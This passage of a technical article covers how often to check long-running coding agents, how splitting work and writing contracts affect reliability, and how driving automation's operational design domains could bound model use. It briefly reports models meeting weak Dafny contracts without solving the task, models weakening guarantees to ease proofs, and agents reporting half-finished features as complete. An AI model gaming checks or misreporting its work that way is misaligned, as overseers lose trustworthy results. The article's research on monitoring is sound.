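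When errors are rare and checks take little work, the best interval is roughly √(v/e), or 20 steps in the main example. Engineers use a similar formula, the Young–Daly rule, to decide how often a long computation on a supercomputer should save its state. The usual version of that rule is √(2v/e), which would give 28 steps. The formulas differ because a computer crash stops the work at once and loses half an interval on average, while a coding error stays hidden until the next check, so the model loses the whole interval. Zhao and colleagues' formula is the version for hidden errors.

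The derivation assumes a constant error rate, but Zhao and colleagues prove that the formula can still bound the expected cost when the rate varies. If the chance of an error at each step always stays between two limits, regardless of what happened earlier, the expected cost lies between the formula's values for those limits. For a model whose error rate varies between 1% and 5%, the expected cost of checking every 7 steps is between 1.69 and 2.25 per accepted step. This guarantee doesn't cover a step that the model can't do at all, because every attempt would fail. It also assumes that the verifier is always right, and the false acceptances discussed earlier would leave some errors in the accepted work.

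### A test on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic steps. At each step, the model multiplied a number by one constant, added another and kept the last 16 digits. It got 4.9% of steps wrong on calibration data. The researchers fixed their predictions before running new chains. They used a program to check the results and counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls.

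For the three settings of model calls per check, the formula correctly predicted that the tested intervals needing the fewest total calls would be 4, 8 and 16 steps. With one call per check and a check every 4 steps, it predicted 24.4 calls per chain, and the measured number was 24.2. By the same formula, checking after every step would take about 34 calls, and checking once at the end about 38.

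| Steps between checks | Predicted attempts per segment | Measured attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.051 | 1.049 |
| 4 | 1.222 | 1.208 |
| 16 | 2.230 | 2.083 |

In a further test, the researchers used their calibration data to pick the lowest-cost policy that would keep failures to at most 10% of chains. They set the cost of a check at 0.874 of an ordinary call, which is what they had measured when the model itself judged a step as right or wrong. The policy they picked was to check every four steps. On 100 new chains, this was also the lowest-cost policy that met the target. One chain failed, and the average cost was 25.2, exactly as predicted.

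The predictions held even though error rates varied sharply between steps. But because the task was arithmetic, the researchers had an unusually good verifier. Their checking program combined the constants for a whole segment into one formula and calculated the right answer directly, and their accounting didn't use the actual amount of computation this took. A test suite can't calculate the right results for a booking service this way. The experiment therefore supports the formula for timing checks when a reliable check exists, but leaves open how well it works with an ordinary test suite.

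### Why the two results differ

MAKER and the checkpoint formula lead to different advice because the work of checking scales differently for agreement and for external checks. In MAKER, comparing answers takes almost no compute, but producing the extra answers means doing the work several more times. Checking twice as many steps by agreement means generating twice as much extra text, so a longer segment saves nothing and makes agreement less likely. A test suite takes about the same time to run however many edits came before it, so running it once for 18 edits is much faster than running it 18 times.

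Zhao and colleagues show that if the work of a check is proportional to the number of steps it covers, the best interval shrinks to a single step, as in MAKER. A reviewer who reads every changed line comes close to this case. Many checks have both a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of steps. If a check takes as much work as v steps, plus another u for each step it covers, the best interval is the same as for a check that takes a fixed v/(1 + u). With e = 1%, a fixed part of 4 steps and one more step's worth of reading for each step covered, the best interval is about 13 steps, compared with 18 for the fixed part alone.

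MAKER's cost formula also leaves out the fixed cost of a call. It treats the cost of a call as proportional to the number of steps in the answer, but the model must also read its instructions and the context it needs on every call. If that reading costs as much as h steps, the cost of voting per step is multiplied by (m + h)/m, where m is the number of steps in a call. For a given lead, the cost per step is then proportional to the checkpoint formula with h in place of v. At 99% per step and h = 4, the best call would cover about 18 steps instead of one. The Towers of Hanoi required little reading, because a call needed only the strategy and the positions of the disks. A model editing the write path would have to read much more code before its first edit.

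Splitting work into small subtasks increases the input a model has to read. In Zhao and colleagues' chains of 16 mathematics problems, solving a whole chain in one call took an average of 1,311 input tokens. Solving one problem per call took 3,217, including the verifier's calls, when each call received only the earlier answers it needed. It took 35,124 when each call received the whole history, because the total then grows with the square of the number of steps. Small subtasks are therefore practical when the harness can identify the information each one needs, but they use far more tokens when it has to pass on everything.

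At a 99% success rate per step, voting takes about 4.1 steps for each accepted step in a million-step job. If each check by a perfect verifier takes as much work as 4 steps, the total is 5.05 steps per accepted step when the verifier runs after every step, but only 1.46 when it runs every 18 steps. The gap between voting and checking every 18 steps widens slowly as jobs get longer, because the lead needed to settle a vote grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, while the best checking interval stays the same. Zhao and colleagues prove that in the hardest cases no method can avoid this growth if it relies on repeated samples alone and can't go back to correct an earlier step. Voting is therefore mainly a substitute for a verifier when no good test exists but correct answers still match each other.

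A team can also combine a light check on every step with a heavier one on every segment, and Zhao and colleagues give a formula for doing so. Suppose a type checker takes a tenth as much work as a step, catches 70% of errors and never rejects correct code, while a perfect test suite takes as much work as four steps. With e = 1%, running the type checker after every step raises the best interval between test runs from 18 steps to about 33 and lowers the average work per completed step from 1.46 steps' worth to 1.36. With e = 5%, the interval rises from 7 to about 13 and the work falls from 2.25 to 1.77. Light, imperfect checks are therefore most valuable in the parts of a job where the model makes the most mistakes.

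### Spacing checks around a weak step

If some steps are less reliable than others, evenly spaced checks waste effort. Suppose a job has 40 steps, all 99% reliable except step 20, which succeeds half the time. A check costs four steps, and the model again redoes everything since the last accepted version. The expected cost of the job depends on where the checks are:

| Checks after steps | Expected cost of the job, in steps |
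|---|---|
| 40 | 130 |
| 20 and 40 | 87 |
| 13, 26 and 40 | 78 |
| 19, 20 and 40 | 67 |

The best of these schedules has a check on either side of the weak step. The check after step 20 catches the error before other work builds on it, and the check after step 19 lets the model repeat only step 20 when that step fails. Leaving out either check raises the total to between 87 and 89. For the theatre, this means checking and saving the rest of the write path before the model starts on the code for simultaneous bookings, then testing that code as soon as it is written.

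Placing checks around the weak step only works if the team knows where that step is. If it puts checks around step 20 but the weak step is really step 30, the job's total is about 91. With three evenly spaced checks, the total is 78 to 80 wherever the weak step falls. In this example, the team should trust its guess if it expects to be right at least about half the time.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculate the best schedule for checks when a person does the checking and each step has its own success rate. They first watched eight people use agents for tasks such as booking travel. The participants usually looked at the final result. If it was wrong, they went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited for it to redo the rest. Their model includes the time each of these stages takes. Unlike the checkpoint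 formula, it lets the person keep the correct steps before the first mistake, but it also counts the time spent looking for that mistake.

The calculation uses dynamic programming, working backward from the end of the job, where there is always a check. For each earlier step, it tries every possible place for the next check and adds up the time for the check, the expected time to find and correct a mistake, and the expected time for the rest of the job, which it has already calculated. It keeps the place with the lowest total. The success rates can come from benchmarks at first, and the program can revise them as it counts the agent's successes and failures on each kind of step.

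Zhou and colleagues tested the resulting schedules with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Compared with checking only at the end, intermediate checks reduced the time to finish a task by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. The researchers had fixed the agents' error rates and speeds in advance, so they could schedule checks using better information than a software team would have. They also didn't test evenly spaced checks, so we can't tell whether uneven spacing contributed to the saving. In the earlier study, people checking the agent's work missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself later.

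### Changing the interval during the work

A team that can't predict where the weak steps are could instead watch the agent and check more often when it seems to be in trouble. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a monitor of this kind for coding agents, using a second model that reads the agent's recent steps and its proposed next action. If the work seems to be going well, the monitor lets the action run and adds some advice. If the agent seems stuck or about to do harm, the monitor discards the action and has the agent choose another.

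The first check comes at the fifth step. Each time the monitor only gives advice, the interval grows by two steps, up to a limit of 20. Each time it discards an action, the interval resets to five. If it discards no actions, the first five checks come at steps 5, 12, 21, 32 and 45.

Wang and colleagues based this design on a preliminary study with SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bugs and feature requests from open-source Python projects. They ran an agent once without a monitor, and it solved 145 tasks and failed 155. They then reran every task with a monitor that checked the agent at fixed intervals. The agent solved 23.9% of the tasks it had previously failed when checked every 3 steps, and 14.2% when checked every 15. It solved at least 88% of the tasks it had previously solved at every interval. Wang and colleagues conclude that only runs in trouble need frequent checks.

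This study's weakness is that the groups depend on the outcome of the first run, which nobody knows during the run. An agent that fails a task once may solve it the next time by chance, and the study doesn't report how many of the 155 tasks a second run without a monitor would have solved. The decline from 23.9% to 14.2% is still some evidence for frequent checks on hard tasks, but it doesn't show that a monitor can detect during a run which kind of task it is checking.

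The main experiment tests that more directly. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and GPT-5.2 as the monitor, the agent solved 17.0% of the tasks alone, 34.0% with an ordinary monitor that gave advice every five steps, and 42.3% with Cadence. Unlike the ordinary monitor, Cadence can both change the interval and discard actions. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues also tested fixed-interval monitors that could discard actions.

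| Timing of checks | Tasks solved | Checks per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 42.3% | 5.9 | 1.03 million |
| Every 3 steps | 45.7% | 12.5 | 1.18 million |
| Every 5 steps | 42.0% | 8.0 | 1.20 million |
| Every 7 steps | 33.3% | 5.1 | 1.03 million |

With the same powers, a monitor that checks every three or five steps solves about as many tasks as the adaptive one. The three-step version solved more, but the difference could be due to chance. The main benefit of adaptive timing was that it used about 13% to 15% fewer tokens. Most of the improvement over the ordinary monitor came from being able to stop a bad action before it ran. The adaptive schedule was sensitive to its settings. When the interval grew by six steps at a time instead of two, the share of tasks solved fell from 42.3% to 34.0%.

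A monitor's benefit also depends on the agent. With GPT-5-mini as the agent, Cadence raised the share of tasks solved only from 48.3% to 53.0%, and the agent solved fewer tasks per token than it did without a monitor. Wang and colleagues note that this agent finished in fewer steps, which gave the monitor less time to intervene. GPT-5-mini may also have benefited less from its monitor's advice, since much of the weaker agent's gain could have come from being advised by a stronger model.

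Another approach ties checks to events in the work instead of step counts. Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, studied agents that operate a computer through its screen. A small, cheap model did the work while two simple classifiers monitored its recent reasoning and actions. When one flagged that the model was stuck, a larger model took over. When the other flagged a milestone, such as a completed form, a larger model checked the work done since the previous milestone.

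Wei and colleagues compared event-driven checks with checks by the same large model every 3, 5 or 7 steps, using whichever interval did best. On desktop tasks, event-driven checks raised the success rate from 55.1% to 58.2% and lowered the cost per task from about 7 cents to 5. On web tasks, success rose from 52.5% to 58.8%, and the cost fell from 24 cents to 21. The desktop gain could easily be chance, because there were only about 360 tasks, so the web result is stronger evidence. The researchers attribute the web gain to the length of the tasks. Web tasks took about ten steps on average, and a check at a fixed step often came too early to find anything useful or too late to prevent the damage from a mistake. However, the fixed-interval version also could not detect when the model was stuck, so better timing may explain only part of the gain.

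Milestones are also hard to detect. Measured against labels from a stronger model, the classifier missed about a third of them, and about 40% of the milestones it reported weren't real. Software work has clearer milestones, the points where the code should compile and behave correctly. A check between these points can reject good work. For example, a change that has renamed a function in only half the files will fail its tests even if every edit so far is right. The team can estimate a suitable interval from the formula and then run the tests at the nearest milestone. Efficiency changes slowly around the best interval, so waiting a few more steps for a milestone does little harm.

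## What is lost where a task is divided

At a milestone, a harness can run the tests and let the same session continue. Ending the session there takes more work, because instructions must be written for the next one, usually by a main session, and the new session must rediscover or guess whatever they leave out. Two sessions may also answer the same design question differently, and their results then have to be reconciled. Some of the faults that appear at that stage are in neither result alone.

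These losses set a minimum standard for a handover. Suppose a job has n parts, each of which succeeds with probability p in one long session and with a higher probability q in a fresh session. Each handover passes on everything the next part needs with probability h. Splitting the job helps only if q^n × h^(n−1) is greater than p^n, which means that h must be greater than

(p/q)^(n/(n−1))

If fresh sessions raise the reliability of each part from 80% to 85%, splitting a job into two parts helps when the handover is more than 89% reliable. With four parts, each handover has to be more than 92% reliable. A team can rarely measure a handover's reliability directly, because a lost detail may cause a failure only much later.

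How errors in the parts affect the whole job depends on how the results are combined. In *On the Design and Analysis of LLM-Based Algorithms*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) calculate limits on the error of a whole job from the errors of its parts. If several calls each count the items in one section of a text, their errors can add up in the total. If a program merges several sorted lists, the largest error in any one list limits the error in the merged list. If several calls write alternative versions of a function and a reliable test picks one, only one version needs to be correct. The storage migration is most like the counting job, since a mistake in any part can spoil the result.

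The number of possible disagreements also grows faster than the number of sessions. Fred Brooks made this point about programmers in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*. Four people form six pairs who may need to agree on something, and ten form 45. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) lists rising coordination overhead, redundant output and limited diversity as explanations researchers have given for the limits of adding agents.

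### Two functions that pass their own tests

Suppose the theatre has one session write the function that reads a ticket's price from the new tables and another write the function that calculates refunds. Both sets of instructions mention "the price", but neither specifies the unit or what a missing price means.

```python
# Session 1
def ticket_price(row) -> int | None:
    return row["price_pence"]        # None: price never recorded

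assert ticket_price({"price_pence": 4000}) == 4000
assert ticket_price({"price_pence": None}) is None

# Session 2
def refund(price: float | None) -> float:
    if price is None:                # None: free ticket
        return 0.0
    return round(price * 0.9, 2)     # 90% of the price, in pounds

assert refund(40.00) == 36.00
assert refund(None) == 0.0
```

All four tests pass. But for a £40 ticket, `refund(ticket_price(row))` returns 3600.0, so the customer receives £3,600 instead of £36. For an old booking with no recorded price, it returns zero, so a customer who paid gets nothing back. A type checker reports no error, because Python's typing rules allow an integer where a function expects a float, and both functions allow None.

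A reviewer who reads only one of the functions will probably find nothing wrong either. Changing either function could fix the units, so it makes little sense to ask which one contains the bug. A test that follows a booking from the table to the refund would catch the wrong unit, and also the other mistake if someone thought to include an old booking without a price.

Disagreements about concurrency are harder to test for. Suppose one session writes code that locks the seat's record during a new booking, while another writes code that allows only one ticket exchange to run at a time. Each method handles hundreds of simultaneous requests of its own kind, but a new booking and an exchange can still claim the same seat at once because neither waits for the other's lock.

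### Dividing by design decisions

To avoid such disagreements, Parnas advised starting with a list of the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and giving each module one to hide. Other modules can then use that module only through functions whose meaning stays the same when the decision changes. In the second version of his indexing program, for example, one module stored the lines, and the others called it to get a character at a given position.

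The migration's four parts are closer to Parnas's first version, which had one module per processing stage. The read path, the write path and the backfill all depend on the layout of the tables, so a late change to the schema mapping could affect all three. Under Parnas's criterion, a storage module would hide the layout behind functions such as `find_booking` and `reserve_seat`, and the rest of the service would not refer to tables directly. The module would also be the one place that defines whether prices are in pence and how to represent an unknown price.

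Dividing a program so that each module hides a design decision often produces the same boundaries as dividing it by model reliability. A session's instructions can leave out decisions hidden in other modules, so both the instructions and the context can be shorter. The functions at the boundary also give the team something definite to test, and if a model has to redo one module, the others can stay as they are.

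Parnas's criterion and division by reliability conflict when an easy part and a hard part depend on the same decision. For example, preventing double bookings may take a rule in the database, code that claims a seat, and a policy for duplicate bookings in the old data. Parnas's criterion keeps these together because they all depend on how the service decides who holds a seat. A team dividing the work by reliability would want to separate the code that handles simultaneous requests, perhaps to give it to a stronger model. Parnas was also concerned with changes over a program's whole life, whereas a subtask may last only an hour, so a boundary that makes this week's handover easy may make the service harder to maintain next year.

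Part of the conflict goes away because a task can be checked partway through without being split. One session can build the whole storage module and stop for tests before and after writing the code that handles simultaneous bookings. Splitting the module is worthwhile only if the benefit of a fresh context exceeds the loss from handing over the shared decision.

### What a contract has to include

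A contract states what a piece of software may assume about its inputs and must guarantee about its outputs. Some programming languages, such as Dafny, have contracts built in. A Dafny programmer writes the assumptions after `requires` and the guarantees after `ensures`, and a verifier tries to prove that the code meets the contract (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026, *AxDafny*). One example in the paper adds the whole numbers from 1 to n. Its contract requires n to be at least zero and ensures that the result equals n(n + 1)/2.

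Suppose function f's contract guarantees Q whenever P is true of its input, and function g's contract guarantees S whenever R is true of its input. If Q implies R, running f and then g guarantees S whenever P is true of f's input. In the refund example, Q would be "a whole number of pence, or None if the price is unknown", and R would be "an amount in pounds, or None if the ticket was free". Q doesn't imply R, and anyone who writes both down can see the mismatch before running any code.

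The rule fails if the first contract leaves out something that the second needs, even if the code is right. *Local Success Does Not Compose*, the project page for the DafnyComp benchmark of Dafny programs, gives the example of `digitSum`, a function that adds up the digits of a number. Its result can't be negative, but if its contract omits that fact and the next function requires a non-negative input, the verifier rejects the combination, because it relies on the contract of `digitSum` and not on the code inside it. A model session that is given only the contract has a similar problem, and must either add an unnecessary check or assume that the result isn't negative.

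Even when contracts fit together, the final guarantee may not cover everything the user wants. Breen and colleagues translated programming-contest problems into Dafny and had their agent write code that met the contracts. On the easy and medium problems, the verifier accepted 127 programs. When the researchers converted these to Python and ran the contest's own tests, only 38 passed. The other 89 all failed by running out of time or memory. The contracts specified the right answers but didn't limit time or memory. The conversion to Python probably also slowed some programs.

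A model can also exploit a weak contract. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, rewarded models during training for writing Dafny programs that the verifier accepted. The reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of the programs met the contract without solving the intended problem. After Tan removed tasks with weak contracts and let the models retry with feedback, the share of accepted programs rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, similarly found that a handful of the contracts they inspected allowed trivial solutions, some because a human author had left out part of what the description asked for.

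Concurrent bookings need more than a contract on each function, because other requests can change the data while a function runs. The team also needs a condition that holds at all times, such as "no seat has two active bookings for the same performance". A rule in the database can enforce this for new bookings, exchanges and any function that a later session adds, whether or not that session knows about the rule.

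### Local success that does not compose

In *Local Success Does Not Compose*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can write contracts that fit together. They used DafnyComp, a set of 300 programs, each a chain of two to five functions in which one function's output is the next one's input. They started with programs that the verifier had accepted, removed the contracts and asked 13 models to write new ones. A model succeeded if the verifier accepted the whole program.

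| Test | Programs the verifier accepted |
|---|---|
| DafnyBench (mainly single functions) | 67.8% |
| MBPP-DFY (single functions) | 58.4% |
| DafnyComp, best model, up to eight attempts | 7% |
| DafnyComp, average of 13 models, up to eight attempts | 1.3% |

The paper gives an average of 3.69% for DafnyComp, but its results for the 13 models average about 1.3%. The best model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. In the conference version, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) expanded the benchmark to 400 programs, including 100 whose functions don't form a simple chain. The best model in that version solved only 2% of the programs that do form a chain, given up to eight attempts.

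The programs have 3.2 functions on average. If each function succeeded independently at the single-function rates, the verifier would accept between 18% and 29% of the programs, so compounding alone doesn't explain the drop. But in DafnyBench the model is given the contracts and fills in missing steps in the proof, while in DafnyComp it has to write the contracts. Xu and colleagues also chose functions with many branches, which are harder to verify even alone. The drop is therefore a poor estimate of how much splitting a task reduces reliability.

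Their analysis of 900 failures gives a better idea of what goes wrong:

- In 39.2%, a contract didn't carry a necessary condition from one function to another, as in the `digitSum` example.
- In 21.7%, the code contradicted its contract or proof. One model asserted that zero was at least one.
- In 14.1%, the model lost track of an argument about a loop or a recursive function.
- The remaining 25% included syntax errors and verifier timeouts.

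Only the first group clearly comes from the boundaries between functions. The next two can occur inside a single function, though longer programs have more places where they can occur.

Xu and colleagues blame the architecture of current models, but their method for building the benchmark casts doubt on this. They had Claude 4 Sonnet translate Python programs into Dafny piece by piece, with up to ten rounds of repair using the verifier's messages. Of 1,200 attempts, 47% produced verified programs, contracts included. The same model later had eight separate attempts to restore the contracts and succeeded on 3.3% of the programs. The tasks differ, since the translation could also change the code, but feedback and small pieces evidently made a great difference. Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, trained much smaller models on Dafny and report that these models beat all the strong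 general models tested on DafnyComp. A lack of practice with contracts may therefore explain much of the failure.

Single-function results have also improved quickly. Breen and colleagues' agent, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, restored the missing proof steps in 92.7% of DafnyBench programs. Both versions of DafnyComp predate the leading models of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence about how those models would do. But a missing guarantee breaks a chain in the same way regardless of the model.

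### Using contracts between subtasks

In *SkillForge*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested a division in which each subtask has a defined input, output and condition for success. One call turns a description into a contract, another writes the code, and others add missing proof steps or repair errors. The verifier's messages determine which repair comes next. The call that writes the code is told not to change the contract, because models sometimes weaken a guarantee to make the proof easier.

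With GPT-5.5, this system produced verified programs for 91.6% of 178 descriptions. The best alternative reached 85.4%, about 11 fewer programs, and reasoning followed by ordinary repair reached 77.5%. The systems also chose repairs differently, so the division into subtasks may account for only part of the lead. Still, the result shows that a division with clear contracts need not lower reliability, at least for the small programs in this test.

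However, complete formal contracts take a long time to write. Yan and colleagues cite a case in which two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to write them for 50 beginner-level programs. Most teams would have to settle for plain-language contracts supported by tests. A contract's structure may matter more than its notation. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) describes an earlier study in which the reliability of model-written specifications depended on the contract's structure, not on the language. That study compared each specification with records from a running system. In the same way, the theatre could check its recorded bookings for missing prices before promising that there are none.

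### Comparing finer and coarser divisions

Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, assigned a job's five subtasks to between one and five workers, keeping the subtasks and tools the same. The job was to work out value-added tax on 40 invented sales, many of them between countries. The subtasks were to classify the product, find the country whose tax applies, look up the rate, check for exemptions, and decide whether the seller or the customer must account for the tax. The last subtask depends on the other four. Santos ran each arrangement five times on every sale.

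| Division | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One worker | 72% |
| Two intermediate divisions | 83% each |
| Five workers, one subtask each | 77% |

Most of the single worker's errors began with the choice of country, while most of the five narrow workers' errors began at the last decision, where one worker had to combine the others' results. We would expect this if narrow subtasks are easier but each boundary adds a risk.

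The evidence is weak, though. The intermediate divisions led the finest one by 12 answers out of 200, which didn't meet the standard Santos set before the experiment. A single agent without a coordinator scored 6.5 points lower than an intermediate division given the same number of tokens, but the difference could be due to chance. Santos calls the study a pilot, and it used tax rules, which are much more orderly than software.

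Santos also inserted a false record in the correct format. It made every arrangement less accurate, harmed the finer divisions most and reversed their ranking. Timeouts did little harm. A narrow worker may be less able to detect a false record because it receives less of the case. A contract that covers only a result's format does not protect against this kind of error.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one kind, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. In the other three, agents followed a coordinator, debated with each other, or did both. The first version of the paper covered 180 combinations of model, task set and arrangement, and the current one covers 260. The table compares the average success rates of the worst and best kinds of team with the single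 agent's.

| Task set | Worst kind of team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | −15% | −2% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | −19% | +2% |

These are relative changes. In financial analysis, for example, where agents could look into news and company filings separately, the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1% with a coordinator. In Minecraft, each action depended on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting, and Kim and colleagues judged that only the third was necessary.

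On software repair, all four kinds of team did slightly worse than the single agent. With only 20 tasks per model, the differences could be due to chance, and the agreement among the teams isn't strong confirmation because all four comparisons use the same single-agent result. The researchers also gave a team and a single agent the same total number of iterations, so each member of a team had fewer. This makes the comparison of cost fair, but it tells a team with money to spare less about whether subagents would help, as they did slightly in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*

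Across all six task sets, adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams without checks and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. These figures come from an estimate of the extra work caused by coordination failures. When they counted failed tasks instead, they found that teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

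### One continuous agent, or several with shared files

Some developers conclude that a coding job should stay with one agent. Santos summarises the argument of Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, that systems of several agents are fragile because their context and implicit decisions are scattered. Kim and colleagues similarly attribute the losses in their teams of agents to having to compress what the agents knew into messages. Writing code involves many small decisions that nobody would think to put in a message, such as using None for a free ticket.

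Dividing tasks has improved results in other work. According to Santos, Anthropic reported that a main agent with subagents scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on its internal test of research tasks, while using about 15 times as many tokens. But agents can usually search for information without having to agree on a design.

The main reply to Cognition's argument is that files can carry much of the missing information. A finished table definition records many of the first session's decisions, and its tests record others. A contract can add the unit of a price and the meaning of a missing value. Breen and colleagues' agent works partly this way. For each new attempt, the model receives the full previous attempt, the verifier's messages, and notes on lessons from all earlier attempts. Breen and colleagues don't report how much the notes helped, and the scratchpad in *Beyond pass@1* brought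 no benefit. The value of notes therefore probably depends on what they contain and whether the session already has the history.

Using a single agent doesn't eliminate handovers, since compacting its conversation can lose the same kinds of detail as dividing the task. On a long job, the team is often choosing between a handover at a point it has picked, with a contract and tests, and one wherever the context runs out.

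Files and contracts can pass on only what someone has recognised as a decision. The team can list most of the decisions for the read path in advance: the fields, their units, and what to return when a value is missing. A session writing the seat-claiming code, however, may discover halfway through that exchanges need the same lock as new bookings. If another session is already writing the code for exchanges, the team has to change the contract and have that session redo part of its work.

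## Stating the conditions under which a model is reliable

A contract describes the code that a subtask must produce, but it doesn't help the theatre's team decide whether to give the subtask to a model. To decide that, the team needs to write down the conditions under which it would rely on a model session. Makers of self-driving vehicles write down such conditions for their systems and call them an operational design domain.

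### How driving automation uses the term

The term "operational design domain" comes from SAE J3016, a standard that defines levels of driving automation. It means the operating conditions that a driving system, or one of its features, is designed for. According to BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), these can include weather, location, time of day, and features of the road or traffic that must be present or absent. In examples from ASAM, an association that develops standards for vehicle testing, a slow shuttle's domain may be fixed city routes that it shares with pedestrians and cyclists, and a motorway system's domain may be a four-lane divided motorway in dry weather.

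ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), sets rules for writing a domain. The boundaries have to be objective, so if a system can handle only light rain, its domain should give a figure, such as less than 2.5 mm an hour. A broad condition includes everything under it, so a domain that allows "rain" also allows a downpour. One condition can depend on another. For example, a vehicle may travel at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain.

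ISO distinguishes the domain from the conditions where the vehicle will operate and from the conditions around it at a given moment. It expects vehicles to meet conditions on real roads that no domain lists, so a vehicle needs a way to handle them.

Regulators have also adopted the idea. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley notes that the draft rules required manufacturers to describe each system's domain, including its geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and traffic.

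### Training data, capabilities and operational profiles

A model's domain depends on trial results, not on its training data. A particular bank's COBOL may lie outside the domain because nobody has tested the model on it, even if the model saw a great deal of COBOL in training. A private repository that the model has never seen can lie inside the domain if trials on similar code support including it.

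A list of capabilities isn't a domain either, because an entry such as "can rewrite database queries" leaves out the conditions under which the model can do it.

An operational profile gives how often each kind of task occurs in actual use. Suppose a domain includes simple lookups, which a model gets right 98% of the time, and reports joining several tables, which it gets right 80% of the time. A team with nine lookups for every report will succeed on 96% of its tasks, while a team with equal numbers of each will succeed on 89%. Both teams are working within the domain, so a single reliability figure means little unless both the domain and the profile are given with it.

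### A sample domain for a coding subtask

In *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, a guide for developers, Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) say it is practically impossible to define a domain for a general-purpose model because its possible inputs are too varied. They recommend defining a domain for each application, along with the application's exact task. For a team that divides its work, the natural choice is to define one for each kind of subtask.

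This table gives a possible domain for one kind of subtask on the theatre's read path. The limits are invented, and a real team would have to set them from its own trials.

| Condition | Inside the domain | When the harness can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Rewrite one function that fetches bookings, with the same results as before | Before the start |
| Language | Python and SQL, without locks or asynchronous code | Before the start and after each edit |
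| Repository size | Up to 50,000 lines | Before the start |
| Files changed | At most three | During the work |
| Context length | At most 60,000 tokens | During the work |
| Tests | At least 20 recorded requests that use the function, with correct answers | Before the start |
| Tools | Reading and editing files, and running tests on a copy of the database | At every tool call |
| Version | The model, harness and standing instructions used in the trials | Before the start |

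The exclusions in the language row follow from ISO's rule about broad conditions. If the team wrote only "Python and SQL", it would be claiming that the model can also be trusted with locks and asynchronous code. The version row also has a counterpart in driving, where the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) provides for an identification number for the software that matters to a vehicle's approval. The version matters because a provider may change a model without changing its name, and the trials would then describe a model the team no longer uses.

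### Entry checks, exit detection and fallback

A written domain protects people only if something enforces it. Under guidance from the University of York, a vehicle's makers should show that it operates safely inside its conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. ISO adds that testers should confirm that a system will not start outside its domain.

A script can do the entry check for the read path. Before a session starts, it searches the function for locks, counts the recorded requests and compares the model's version with the one used in the trials. If any condition fails, the subtask goes elsewhere.

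The entry check can't establish how many files the session will change, because that becomes clear only as the work proceeds. The harness therefore has to keep count during the session. It should not rely on the model's own count, since the agents that rebuilt the Linux utilities reported half-finished features as complete. ISO also calls for a vehicle to predict when it is about to leave its domain, early enough to respond. A harness could similarly have the model finish its current edit and write its handover at 50,000 tokens, before the 60,000-token limit.

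The fallback is what happens when a condition fails. In driving, it may be a request for a person to take over, a mode with lower performance, or a manoeuvre that ends in what the EU regulation calls a minimal risk condition, with the vehicle stable and stopped. In a coding session, the equivalent is to return to the last version of the code that passed its tests and note which condition failed. The model could also continue in a reduced mode, where it can read code and propose changes but not apply them.

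Stopping a coding session is usually much easier than stopping a car on a motorway, because the harness can restore the files. The backfill is an exception, because a session that stops while copying live bookings may leave some records in both databases and others in only one. The team would have to prepare a fallback before the copying starts, perhaps by keeping the old database as the primary one until a separate check has compared every record.

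The team should also test whether the harness enforces these conditions. They could submit a function that contains a lock and confirm that the harness rejects it, then submit a job that requires changes to a fourth file and confirm that the harness stops the job and restores the code.

### Splitting a task to fit the domain

Mock and colleagues illustrate a domain with a small language puzzle. A text describes someone flipping a coin, and the model has to work out whether heads or tails ends up on top. The domain includes only texts with at most two flips.

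This boundary marks the limit of what the application is claimed to handle, and the model might do well or badly at three or more flips. The entry check is simple because the flips are easy to count before the model answers.

A program could bring a text with ten flips inside the domain by cutting it into five pieces of two flips and telling each call which side was up at the start of its piece. If each piece came out right 99% of the time, independently, all five would be right about 95% of the time. But the pieces have to resemble the trials in other ways too. If every trial started with heads up, cutting the text could create pieces that start with tails up, a kind of input the trials didn't test.

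Besides giving the team a place to check, a split can therefore bring part of a job inside the domain where the model is reliable, or separate the part that will stay outside so that a person or another method can handle that part.

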